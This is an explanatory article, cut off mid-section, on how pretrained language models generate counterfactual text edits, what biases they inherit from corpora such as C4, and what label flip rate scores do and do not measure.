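# Counterfactual text written by pretrained language models: inherited flaws, misleading scores and human checks

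## What is counterfactual text, and how does a language model write it?

Counterfactual text is text that a person or program has edited, usually as little as possible, to change its label. The label is the category a text falls into for some task, such as positive or negative for a film review. A GPT-4o prompt in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) begins with an example that changes "I love this movie" to "I dislike this movie", which changes the label from positive to negative. Researchers use such pairs to explain a text classifier's decisions and to train better classifiers.

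The other standard test case is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The label applies to the pair, and the editor may change either sentence. In an example from *CREST*, a system for generating counterfactuals (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023), the premise describes a woman "in the middle of hitting a tennis ball" and entails the hypothesis "A woman is playing tennis". Replacing "tennis" with "basketball" in the hypothesis changes the label to contradiction.

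People wrote the first large collections of counterfactual text by hand. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), crowd workers revised film reviews and inference pairs. Each revision took four to five minutes and cost about 80 cents to write and verify. In large part because of this cost, researchers turned to generators, which are language models that write the counterfactual text.

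The formal version is short. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, which covers 66 studies, start from a text x to which a model f gives the label y. A counterfactual for a different label y′ is the text c that solves this problem:

minimise dist(x, c), subject to f(c) = y′

The counterfactual is the text closest to x among all the texts that f would put in the new category. The distance might count changed words or compare meanings. No practical method solves the problem exactly, because there are far too many possible texts to search, so "closest" is best read as an aim. For example, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, concede that part of one of their edits might have been enough to change the label.

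### Whose label has to change?

Most of the trouble with counterfactual text starts with the letter f, which can stand for two quite different authorities.

If the purpose is explanation, f is the explained model, the classifier whose decision someone wants to understand. The edit must change that model's output, and it may do so in a way no human reader would endorse. In an example from Ross and colleagues, a reviewer praised a war film, including its "outstanding acting abilities", and rated it 7/10. MiCE changed the rating to 4/10 and left the praise alone, and the classifier switched from positive to negative. This edit is an excellent explanation because it reveals that the classifier may rely on the rating and ignore the rest of the review.

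The same text would be a bad training example. Counterfactual data augmentation adds counterfactual texts, with their new labels, to a classifier's training data, so the *true* label, the one a careful reader would give, must change. A glowing review with 4/10 at the bottom is still mostly a positive review. Labelling it "negative" would teach the next classifier the shortcut that the explanation had just uncovered. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes flipping true labels for augmentation from flipping predictions for explanation.

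The two kinds of edit can differ even when both succeed. Ross and colleagues took 76 film reviews for which a human edit had changed both the true label and the classifier's prediction, and ran MiCE on the originals. MiCE changed the prediction every time, but it altered only about 30% of the words that the human editors had altered. Several different edits can change the prediction for the same review, so a single counterfactual is rarely the only answer to "what would have changed the decision?"

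### T5 and span infilling

MiCE and CREST both generate text with T5, the Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, a Google model whose input and output are both plain text. Its encoder processes the whole input and turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers that reflects its context. Its decoder then generates the output one token at a time, using the encoder's numbers and the tokens it has already generated.

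T5 acquired its general command of English in pretraining, on a very large collection of web pages. The main task was span infilling: a program hides stretches of a text and the model has to write the missing words. Raffel and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." Hide "for inviting" and "last", and the encoder receives:

Thank you (gap 1) me to your party (gap 2) week.

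The correct output is "for inviting" for gap 1 and "last" for gap 2. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make those words more probable. The final T5 models were trained on roughly a trillion tokens of text, with 15% of the tokens hidden in stretches that averaged three tokens. Raffel and colleagues also mixed some ordinary labelled tasks into this stage.

Infilling is useful for editing because the model has already learned to make new text fit the words around it. But several words may fit the same gap. Both "wonderful" and "dreadful" fit after "the film was", and a T5 model that has only been pretrained will choose between them based on the surrounding words and what was common in its training data. To steer the choice, researchers fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for a much shorter time, on a smaller set of texts suited to the task.

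T5 comes in several sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. MiCE used the 220-million version as its editor, and CREST used the 60-million one. Both are small compared with some of the instruction-following models that now do this work, which have 70 billion parameters or more, over a thousand times as many as CREST's editor.

### Hiding the words that matter and filling the gaps

One of the film reviews that Treviso and colleagues print begins, "If you haven't seen this, it's terrible. It is pure trash." The reviewer says they saw the film about 17 years ago and are "still screwed up from it". The review is labeled negative, and the generator has to write a positive version.

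The editor is first fine-tuned on labelled reviews, without seeing any counterfactuals. Each input is the review's own label followed by the review with some words hidden, and the editor learns to restore the original words. If our review were in the training set, the input would be "negative" followed by the review with everything from "terrible" to "trash" hidden, and the correct output would be the hidden words. Over thousands of reviews, the editor learns which words tend to fill such gaps under "negative" and which under "positive". CREST uses true labels for this step, while MiCE can use either true labels or the explained model's predictions, which helps when the person asking for an explanation has no labelled data.

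Generation then begins with choosing which words to hide. MiCE computes gradients on the model being explained, which measure how strongly a small change in a token's numerical representation would change the model's score for a label, and hides the tokens with the largest gradients. CREST uses a learned rationale instead. Its masker is a classifier with two parts that train together. The first part selects a limited share of the tokens, capped at 30% or 50% in the main experiments, and the second predicts the label from those tokens alone. CREST hides the selected tokens because the prediction depends only on them.

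Suppose the masker hides everything from "terrible" to "trash". The program writes "positive" in front of the remaining text and passes it to the editor, which has never before received a label that contradicts the original review. As in training, the editor fills the gap with words that suit both the label and the surrounding text. CREST's version of the opening reads "If you haven't seen this movie, it's worth seeing. It's very funny." A version of MiCE that Treviso and colleagues ran for comparison has "it's a great movie" and drops the second sentence.

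Both versions keep the ending, so the film is now very funny, or great, but the viewer is still screwed up from it 17 years later. The result may read as a joke, but it is what one should expect from a procedure that rewrites the hidden parts of the text and copies the rest. The method relies on the editor handling a positive label paired with the remains of a negative review, a combination that did not occur in its training.

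The editor's input also leaves out the words being replaced, showing only where the gap is and the text on either side. In another of Treviso and colleagues' samples, CREST made a positive film review negative, as intended, but also changed its subject. The original reviewer enjoys a scene in a film about Einstein in which physicists playing badminton wait for someone to "retrieve the birdie". In the negative version, the viewer has "watched the zombies" and the object to retrieve is "the junkie".

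MiCE and CREST differ most in the next step, where only MiCE checks its edits against the explained model as it goes. MiCE tries different amounts of masking, up to 55% of the tokens, and samples 15 fillings for each amount. It keeps the candidates that come nearest to the new label and stops as soon as one gets that label. This takes up to three rounds, and about 15 seconds for an average review. CREST fixes the amount of masking in advance and returns the editor's most probable text, whether or not any classifier assigns it the new label. Users can filter out the failures afterwards.

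Ross and colleagues tested how much the opposite label contributes by removing the labels from both fine-tuning and generation. MiCE still changed the classifier's prediction on 99.4% of film reviews, but the edits grew from 17% of a review's words to 37%. So the label mainly keeps the edit small, while the flip depends largely on the search, which keeps proposing texts until the prediction changes. A near-perfect success rate therefore does not by itself show that the editor has learned what makes a review positive.

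### Polyjuice and prompting

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a fine-tuned GPT-2, an earlier language model that writes from left to right by predicting the next token. Wu and colleagues trained it on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. Unlike the T5 editors, it learned from examples of one sentence changed into another, and its input includes the whole original sentence. For the sentence "It is great for kids", T5 without fine-tuning, given the sentence with "for kids" hidden, suggested "idea" and "to meet you" as replacements, while Polyjuice suggested "for any audience".

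A user steers Polyjuice with control codes, which are keywords for types of change. The eight codes include *negation*, *quantifier*, *insert* and *delete*. Given "A dog is embraced by the woman", *negation* produces a dog that is not embraced, *quantifier* produces three dogs, and *lexical*, which swaps a single word or noun phrase, produces a dog that the woman attacks. The user can also use blanks to mark where the change should go.

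None of these codes specifies a label. Polyjuice produces a varied pool of edits, and users select from them afterwards. To explain a classifier, they look at how its output responds to each edit, and to build training or test data, they ask people to label the edits. When Wu and colleagues built test sets this way, they dropped the edits that kept the original's label, which made up 40% to 63% of the total, depending on the task. Discarding so many edits is wasteful, but Polyjuice separates explanation from data-building more cleanly than MiCE or CREST does, because nobody has to assume in advance that the label has changed.

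Most recent work skips the special training. Researchers instead write a request, or prompt, to an instruction-tuned model, one that has been trained further to follow written instructions. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses three state-of-the-art methods for comparison, and all three work by prompting.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete prompt. The model first classifies the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative. A new request gives the model this label, defines a counterfactual explanation in a sentence, and asks for minimal changes that would make the classifier predict "positive". The model returns "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising" and then classifies this edit as positive. The result is a self-generated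 counterfactual explanation because the model edits an input to show what would have changed its own answer.

The label has changed, and the sentence is better English than most of what the T5 editors produce. But it is hard to call the edit minimal, because only four of the eleven original words survive and the point about the audience is gone. MiCE's search favours small edits, whereas with a plain prompt we can only ask the model for them. Some prompts therefore describe the old two-stage method for the model to follow. Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a variant in which the model first lists the words behind its decision ("dull, predictable, failed, engage") and then may change only those. In their study of six languages, Wang and colleagues gave the model one worked example and had it find the influential words, think of replacements and put them in.

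When the generator and the explained model are different models, the generator may misidentify the words that influence the explained model. MiCE takes its gradients from the explained model, so the words it hides are ones to which that model is sensitive. In the six-language study, the explained model was a separate, much smaller classifier, and the generator had no access to its workings. The generator's list of "influential words" was therefore a guess, and its accuracy depended on how far the two models had picked up the same cues. *iFlip* partly addresses this problem by testing each attempt on the explained model. If the label has not changed, it sends the text back to the generator with feedback, which can be the explained model's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced its prediction, or the generator's own written critique.

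Prompting also makes it easy to confuse the two uses, because a prompt can include either the predicted label or the true one. Kalyvas and colleagues tell the model which label it *predicted*. The GPT-4o prompt with "I love this movie" gives the sentence's *true* sentiment but still calls the result a counterfactual explanation. The two labels will almost always agree for such a simple sentence, but they differ on the reviews that a classifier gets wrong, which most need explaining.

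### Four criteria and a warning

Whatever the method, researchers mostly judge the results by four criteria:

- Validity: the edited text has the intended new label, according to the explained model, to a judge model (another model that someone brings in to decide) or to people.
- Closeness: the edited text differs little from the original.
- Fluency: the text reads as grammatical, coherent and natural.
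- Diversity: the generator offers a range of different edits, and does not simply insert "not" every time.

Treviso and colleagues report mostly good scores on all four for CREST. In the paper's Limitations section, they warn that their counterfactuals, which come from T5, "may carry all the limitations within these models". They urge caution about any claim for the quality of the texts that goes beyond the metrics they report, especially where the claim might affect society.

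This warning is more candid than what most papers of its kind offer, but it is very general and lists no specific limitation. A flaw might come from the web pages T5 was trained on or from the model's small size. CREST's editor was also fine-tuned on film reviews or inference pairs, and a separate masker selected the words it could change, so an odd sentence in the output could come from T5, the fine-tuning or the masker. Generators built on GPT-2 or on a current instruction-tuned model will have other flaws, and the same warning would apply to them equally well with the model's name changed.

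It is also unclear how much the reported metrics cover. The paper contains automatic scores, ratings of 50 reviews and 50 inference pairs by four doctoral students, and accuracy figures for classifiers trained with the counterfactuals. Advising caution beyond these metrics assumes that the metrics themselves are reliable, which depends on what each one measures. A classifier's positive label shows only how the classifier responds to a text, as in the case of the review with the altered score.

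The authors advise caution but don't say what it involves. They don't tell someone who plans to train a hate-speech filter on generated counterfactuals what to check in the texts or what finding should stop the project.

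## What can a generator inherit from its pretraining?

A generator's edits can reflect its training data because a label usually leaves it many words to choose from. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, test models for stereotypes with pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". Suppose a generator has to make the "diligent" version negative by replacing that word, which is hidden from it. "Lazy", "rude", "corrupt" and "boring" would all fit the label, so the choice among them depends on what the model learned to expect in sentences about Italy. If the web pages in its training data called Italians lazy more often than boring, it is more likely to choose "lazy".

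Bayes' rule makes this precise:

P(word | context, label) ∝ P(word | context) × P(label | word, context)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the word in this context without a label. The second is the probability of the label once the word is in place. If "lazy" and "boring" make the sentence equally negative, the second factor is the same for both. A model that assigns "lazy" four times the probability of "boring" without a label will therefore do the same under the label "negative". Real editors only approximate this rule, and fine-tuning on labelled texts also shifts the first factor, but the rule still explains why specifying a label doesn't remove a stereotype that fits the label.

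The way a generator selects its final text can strengthen the preference. CREST returns the editor's most probable text, so a four-to-one preference for "lazy" over "boring" would produce "lazy" every time. MiCE samples several fillings, so "boring" could also appear.

A counterfactual can match its target label and still be false. In a six-language study, Wang and colleagues had models change the topic of a sentence from sports to travel. The original said that a footballer named Vidal had joined Barcelona from Sevilla three seasons earlier. The English, German and Spanish versions mostly replaced "join" with a verb such as "travel" or "visit". The Arabic version added Dubai, which the original does not mention. Dubai suits the topic, and the prompt did not require the new sentence to be true. Every counterfactual is partly invented, and nobody expects the positive version of a bad review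 to report a real opinion. Invention does more harm when the sentence makes a claim about a real person or a group of people, because readers may believe it and a classifier may learn it.

### The web pages behind T5

T5 was pretrained on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). Raffel and colleagues built C4 from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, using filters meant to leave only natural English. The filters removed lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) later audited C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and counted 365 million documents, each the text of a single web page, and 156 billion tokens.

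The website that contributes the most text to C4 is Google's patent search. Google translates foreign patents into English by machine, and more than a tenth of the patents in C4 come from offices that require some other language. That figure is an upper limit on the share of machine translations, since many offices also accept a translated version. Some older patents are scans, and the software that converts them to text misspells some words and skips others. T5 therefore learned part of its English from the output of other programs. The effect on an edited film review is probably small, because patent prose rarely resembles the words around a gap in a review.

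A geographic tilt is more likely to show. Of 175,000 pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many. Many site owners rent servers abroad, so a page's host location is only a rough guide to where its author lives. Still, when an edit calls for a school, a holiday or a politician, a generator pretrained on such pages will probably tend to supply an American one.

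C4 also contains some of the texts used to test models. Dodge and colleagues searched it for benchmark inputs, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They found 11.0% of the test sentences from SST-2, a benchmark of film review sentences, and 15.2% of the premises and 14.2% of the hypotheses from MNLI, a natural language inference benchmark. These matches had no labels, so T5 could not have learned the answers from them, but it may have memorised the sentences. An editor that has memorised a sentence will assign unusually high probability to the original words when filling a gap, whatever the label. It may therefore edit familiar benchmark sentences differently from new ones, though Dodge and colleagues did not test for this.

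### What the blocklist removed

Another filter discarded every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without this filter and got 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, so the filter had removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, whatever its subject.

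To find out what was missing, they sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics.

The filter was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned the other identities Dodge and colleagues checked, which were gender, race and religion. They read a sample of 50 discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

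Dialect made an even larger difference. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Of the documents that remained, 97.8% were White-aligned and 0.07% were African American English. These categories come from a statistical model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data, so they describe the language of a page and can't establish who wrote it.

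Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such data to do badly on text from and about minorities. When T5 fills a gap in a review written in African American English, it does so after seeing White-aligned pages about 1,400 times as often as pages in that dialect. It may well fill the gap in the wrong dialect, or misjudge which words are negative in the right one. The effect on the model's associations is harder to predict. The blocklist removed both pornography and the marriage debates, so the remaining text about gay people could be kinder or harsher than the web as a whole. Hate-speech data are a severe test of these problems because they are full of identity terms and dialect, while film reviews are a mild one.

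### From the corpus to the model's output

An association in the corpus may not appear in what a model writes. Dodge and colleagues looked for one that did, using UnifiedQA, a 2020 version of T5 further trained to answer questions. They gave it 294,000 multiple-choice questions, each comparing two of 15 ethnicities. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman are taking classes together, and the question is "Who was a bad driver?" Nothing in the text supports either answer, so a consistent choice shows that the model has learned an association. Each question was paired with one about a good quality.

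"Jewish" and "Arab" were among the most polarised of the 15, with UnifiedQA favouring "Jewish" and disfavouring "Arab". C4 has a matching gap, since 73.2% of the positive and negative words in the same paragraph as "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". That gap of 7.5 percentage points was only 4.5 in *New York Times* articles, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles.

Dodge and colleagues measured a bias in the corpus and a bias in a model, but they say they have not shown that one causes the other. UnifiedQA's question-answering data could also have contributed to the model's bias. The audit is even weaker evidence about counterfactual text, because it includes no counterfactual edits. UnifiedQA had to choose between two ethnicities, which an editor filling a gap in a film review will seldom have to do. The T5 editors in MiCE and CREST probably have some version of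 the same association, but how often it affects their edits is unknown.

Later work on fully open models strengthens the evidence for a link between corpus and output. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied the 2024 model OLMo 7B and its pretraining corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they took 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. They then collected more than three million responses from OLMo and two tuned versions of it, using prompts that were neutral, flattering or critical about the occupation. The base model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", while the tuned versions answered questions.

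The base model's texts closely followed the gender imbalances in the corpus and exaggerated them. The average distance from an even split between men and women was 0.25 in the corpus and 0.35 in the texts, where 0.35 corresponds to a split of 85 to 15. Filling a gap is much more like continuing a sentence than answering a multiple-choice question, so these texts are better evidence than multiple-choice answers that an editor inherits imbalances from its pretraining.

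For each sentence pair in two stereotype benchmarks, Yahia and colleagues measured how much more often the stereotyped words occur together in the corpus than chance would predict, and subtracted the same figure for the opposite version. They compared the result with the model's preference between the two versions at successive stages of training, for OLMo 2 1B (2025) and Pythia 1B (2023). The two measures were uncorrelated at the start of training but consistently correlated from step 2,000 onwards. The correlation grew over the same early period in which the models were learning to predict text at all. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to explain unless the models learn stereotypes in the same way as they learn other word patterns.

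These benchmarks are limited as evidence about counterfactuals because they compare words that differ in sentiment, such as "lazy" and "diligent". An instruction to write a positive or negative sentence would already determine that choice. The benchmarks don't measure the preference between "lazy" and "boring", which is the kind that matters for an edit. A simple experiment to measure it would be to give a generator the same sentence about several nationalities, request a negative version of each, and compare the insults.

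### The errors that generators make

Researchers have more direct evidence about errors other than stereotypes. Wang and colleagues examined edits by three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B (2024), Llama3.3-70B (2024) and Gemma3-27B (2025). The models edited sentence pairs for natural language inference and single sentences, each on one of seven topics.

The most obvious error is returning the original text unchanged as its own counterfactual, which the models did in 6.7% of cases on the topic task and 2.1% on inference. A copy can never change the explained model's prediction. Across models and languages, about 15% of the topic outputs and 59% of the inference outputs failed to change it. Copies therefore account for a little under half of the failures on topics but fewer than one in twenty on inference, where the models usually edited the text but not enough to change the prediction.

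Copying looks like a failure to follow instructions. The prompt calls for a new label and no unnecessary changes, and a copy meets only the second requirement. A shortage of training data in a language cannot be the whole cause, because although languages such as Hindi and Swahili had the highest copy rates on the inference task, English and Spanish had among the highest rates on the topic task.

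The second error is crude negation, in which a model adds "not" and leaves the rest alone. This often fails to change the label. In topic classification, for example, "the team did not win the match" is still about sport. In inference, negating the premise can turn entailment into contradiction, but it will rarely produce a neutral pair. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned in pretraining to treat negation as a simple sign of reversed meaning. That is plausible, but the instruction to make minimal edits also favours adding a single word, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

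The third error is self-contradiction. One of the multilingual edits states both that an event took place and that it was prohibited. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) measures how common this is in product reviews, where an edit should change the opinion of one feature and leave the others alone. In its standard example, an edit of "The trackpad is nice and smooth" makes the trackpad "poor and smooth". Among edits that had passed an automatic filter, contradictions remained in 10.9% of those from a T5-based method and 14.6% of those from a method that only prompts a model to rewrite the sentence.

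The method is largely responsible for the error in the trackpad case because, like CREST's, it rewrites some words and copies the rest. But a prompted model, which can see the whole sentence and is free to rewrite it to repair a contradiction, did slightly worse. That freedom also allows changes nobody requested. In 36% of the prompted model's edits, the opinion of at least one other feature changed too, compared with 19% for the T5-based method.

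Incomplete edits leave behind words that belong to the old label. When the models moved the Vidal sentence from sports to travel in Swahili, they kept the reference to three seasons, which left the topic ambiguous. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) report a related failure in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, where they had GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, write out its reasoning before editing. In one inference example, the premise says that locals call a railway station the Taj Mahal, and the hypothesis gets the nickname wrong. GPT-3.5 correctly identified the wrong name and proposed a replacement, but then produced a near copy of the premise instead of making the proposed change. The error was therefore in carrying out the steps rather than in the knowledge needed for the edit.

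Finally, the models sometimes answered in the wrong language. They nearly always wrote in English, German or Spanish when asked to, but when asked for Arabic or Swahili they often wrote in English instead. A likely cause is that most training data contains little Arabic or Swahili. All the prompts were in English, which must also have contributed.

### Do the errors follow the amount of training data?

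If pretraining were the main source of the errors, generators should do worst in the languages with the least text on the web. The table gives the label flip rates reported by Wang and colleagues, the percentages of edits that changed the prediction of the model being explained.

| Language | Inference, Qwen2.5-7B | Inference, Gemma3-27B | Inference, Llama3.3-70B | Topics, Qwen2.5-7B | Topics, Gemma3-27B | Topics, Llama3.3-70B |
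|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45 | 43 | 51 | 92 | 88 | 87 |
| Spanish | 49 | 40 | 45 | 73 | 81 | 83 |
| German | 47 | 38 | 42 | 77 | 79 | 78 |
| Arabic | 44 | 38 | 37 | 89 | 88 | 89 |
| Hindi | 40 | 36 | 41 | 90 | 81 | 85 |
| Swahili | 38 | 34 | 34 | 85 | 87 | 91 |

The inference columns fit the prediction fairly well. Swahili comes last for all three models, and English or Spanish comes first. The topic columns do not fit it at all, since Arabic and Swahili mostly do better than Spanish and German.

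The model being explained, a multilingual version of Google's 2018 model BERT, may be part of the reason. It identifies the right topic for only 38% of the Arabic sentences, compared with 88% of the English ones. Because its Arabic predictions are mostly wrong, they may change for no good reason, which would inflate the Arabic rates.

Wang and colleagues also had each model write its edit in English and then translate it. For Llama3.3-70B, this raised the flip rate for Swahili inference pairs from 34% to 45%. The model may write Swahili well enough but find the right edit more easily in English. Or the flip rate may have risen only because translation changes more of the text and so has more chances to disturb the classifier. The translated Swahili versions were far less similar to the originals than the direct edits were, which fits the second explanation. The language comparison therefore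 gives only limited support to a pretraining effect on the harder task.

### When the generator also chooses the new label

A review has only one opposite label, but many tasks have more than two categories, so someone has to choose the edit's target. Li and colleagues left that choice to GPT-3.5 in relation extraction, the task of naming how two things in a sentence are related. They used a benchmark with ten relations, including Entity-Origin (a thing and where it comes from) and Message-Topic, and took ten sentences for each. They repeated the experiment with nine prompts, each with a different target relation in its worked example, so that the result would not depend on a single example.

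GPT-3.5 chose a few target relations more often than others, especially abstract ones such as Entity-Origin. Li and colleagues measured how abstract each relation was by counting the more general terms above the words of its name in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific. The fewer such terms a relation had, the more often GPT-3.5 chose it, except for Message-Topic.

Pretraining may partly explain this, since common relations may have an advantage there. But abstract relations are also easier to satisfy, because almost anything can have an origin, while few pairs of nouns can be an instrument and its user. A person in a hurry might make the same choice, and Li and colleagues did not compare GPT-3.5 with people. The collection ends up with too many examples of some relations and too few of others. This is easy to correct by specifying the target, as most of the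 methods for sentiment and inference already do.

Specifying the target would not prevent the other errors that Li and colleagues found when they inspected 100 of these edits by hand. The two main causes of bad edits were putting the two related things in the wrong order and expressing a relation between the wrong pair of things. In one case, GPT-3.5 changed a flight that departs from an airport into one that arrives at an airport. The new sentence is fine, but GPT-3.5 labeled it Destination-Entity, which would be right only if the airport came before the flight.

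GPT-3.5 classified sentiment with about 93% accuracy, and its sentiment counterfactuals raised the accuracy of small classifiers by about 11 percentage points. On the harder of two relation benchmarks it scored only 22%, and its counterfactuals lowered the classifiers' scores by about 4 points. Task difficulty is the best explanation for the difference, since a model that cannot recognise a relation cannot be expected to write an example of it.

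### Have newer data, tuning and larger models helped?

The corpus for T5, a 2019 model, had an unusually blunt filter. Developers have since replaced word lists with more careful methods, but the trade-off that Dodge and colleagues found remains. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters described in them. The filters reduced harmful text but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even rarer in the data.

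*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) gives examples of filters flagging useful text and missing harmful text. The Dolma filter flagged a sentence of practical health advice that one annotator wanted to keep for the sake of people with the condition. All four tested filters kept a sentence that an annotator described as sexualising people by race.

Changing the mixture of sources has not solved the problem either. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models from 2025, each with about a billion parameters, that differed only in their training data. On one of the stereotype benchmarks, where 50% means no preference, a model trained on Dolma preferred the stereotype in 61.0% of pairs, and one trained on DCLM-Baseline, a corpus from 2024, did so in 61.9%. A mixture of three parts DCLM-Baseline to one part Dolma gave 63.5%, worse than either alone. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the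 gender scores closer to 50%, but the race score rose on one benchmark and fell on the other.

The evidence on instruction tuning is more complicated. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied the 11-billion-parameter T5 and OLMo 7B for cognitive biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. They tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, then measured 32 biases in every version. If the instruction data were the main source of these biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar biases.

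The models grouped more by their pretraining than by their instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well the groups hold together, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Both scores are low, so pretraining doesn't explain most of the variation, though it explains more than the instruction data does. Tuning could still have large effects. For one bias, in which a believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid, T5's score went from about zero to 0.50 after its original instruction tuning, while OLMo's went from about zero to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions kept the direction of their pretrained model, so tuning seems to bring out a tendency that was already there.

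The same division appears with stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues found that tuning barely changed the preferences of three small models from 2024 and 2025. The preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. Thaler and colleagues examined generated text and found a bigger shift. Two tuned versions of OLMo 7B mentioned women far more often than the base model did, and the average distance from an even gender split fell from 0.35 to 0.21 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The prompts may explain part of this difference, since only the base model was given openings to continue. The second version over-represented women in most occupations. Even so, women remained less common in traditionally male jobs than in other jobs. This suggests that a tuned generator will write counterfactuals with fewer glaring stereotypes than T5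 does, but that the underlying pattern will remain.

Recent models still produce harmful stereotypes. *StereoTales* (2026) records them in open-ended text from 23 models in ten languages. The number of stereotypes in a language did not correlate significantly with that language's share of the web, but ten languages are too few for a strong test. All the people who rated the harm were in the United Kingdom.

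Tuning after pretraining has improved counterfactuals for sentiment. Li and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, from 2023, which share their pretraining and differ only in the later training. They judged each version by the accuracy of a small classifier trained on a handful of examples plus the model's counterfactuals. On sentiment, the classifier was 10 to 14 percentage points more accurate with the chat version's counterfactuals than with the base version's at every model size. Counterfactuals from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter base versions made the classifier slightly less accurate than using none. On inference, the chat versions had no clear advantage. When asked for a contradiction, they tended to write something neutral, which suggests a misunderstanding of the label.

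Model size had much less effect. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters raised average sentiment accuracy by only two or three points, and the chat version did no better on inference. In the six-language study, the average flip rates of the three newer models, in order of size, were 84%, 84% and 86% on topics and 44%, 38% and 42% on inference. These models come from three developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it provides no evidence that a model with ten times the parameters edits better.

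None of these results on size cover models above 70 billion parameters, and Yahia and colleagues tested none above 13 billion. The newest model here with published error rates for its counterfactuals is Gemma3-27B, from 2025, and much stronger models are now in use. These should copy the input less often and carry out their own plans more reliably, because those errors come from failing to follow instructions, and newer models follow instructions better. There is less reason to expect their edits to be free of stereotypes, since a stereotyped edit can follow the instructions perfectly.

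## What does a validity score measure?

The usual validity score is the label flip rate, the share of counterfactuals whose label differs from that of the original text. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, define it for N counterfactuals as

LFR = (1/N) Σ 1(y′ₖ ≠ yₖ)

Here yₖ is the label of the k-th original and y′ₖ is the label of its edited version. The term 1(…) equals 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. So if 75 of 100 edits get a new label, the rate is 75%.

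The score is easy to calculate, but its meaning depends on where the label y′ comes from. The war-film review whose rating MiCE lowered counts as a flip if the explained model assigns the label, but as a failure if most readers do, and a separate judge model could go either way. A published flip rate therefore means little until we know who or what assigned the labels.

Papers also differ in what they count as a success:

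| Source | Who labels the edited text | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues (MiCE) | The explained model | It predicts the target label |
| *iFlip* | The explained model | Its prediction differs from its prediction for the original |
| Treviso and colleagues (CREST) | A separate RoBERTa classifier | It predicts the target label |
| *Truth or Twist?* | Judge models and, separately, people | The label differs from the original's true label |

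When a task has three labels instead of two, a classifier's prediction can change to a label other than the target. In one *iFlip* example, the premise has a girl pushing a scooter over grass and the hypothesis is "The girl is outside". The classifier predicts neutral, and the generator has to produce a contradiction. It moves the girl indoors, which any reader would accept as a contradiction, but the classifier still predicts neutral. After two more rewrites, with the girl still indoors, the classifier switches to entailment. The flip rate counts the early versions as failures and the last one as a success, although they all contradict the hypothesis.

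The score also depends on which label is used for the original text. The *Truth or Twist?* formula uses the true label, so a judge that misclassifies the original will count an unchanged copy as a flip. Llama3-8B, one of that study's judges, scored only about 51% on ordinary inference pairs, so it might count around half of all copies as successful counterfactuals. Under the *iFlip* formula, a copy always scores zero.

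### Changing the prediction without changing the meaning

A classifier scores each label and predicts the one with the highest score. When the top two scores are almost equal, a trivial edit to the text can change the prediction, whether or not the edit would matter to a reader.

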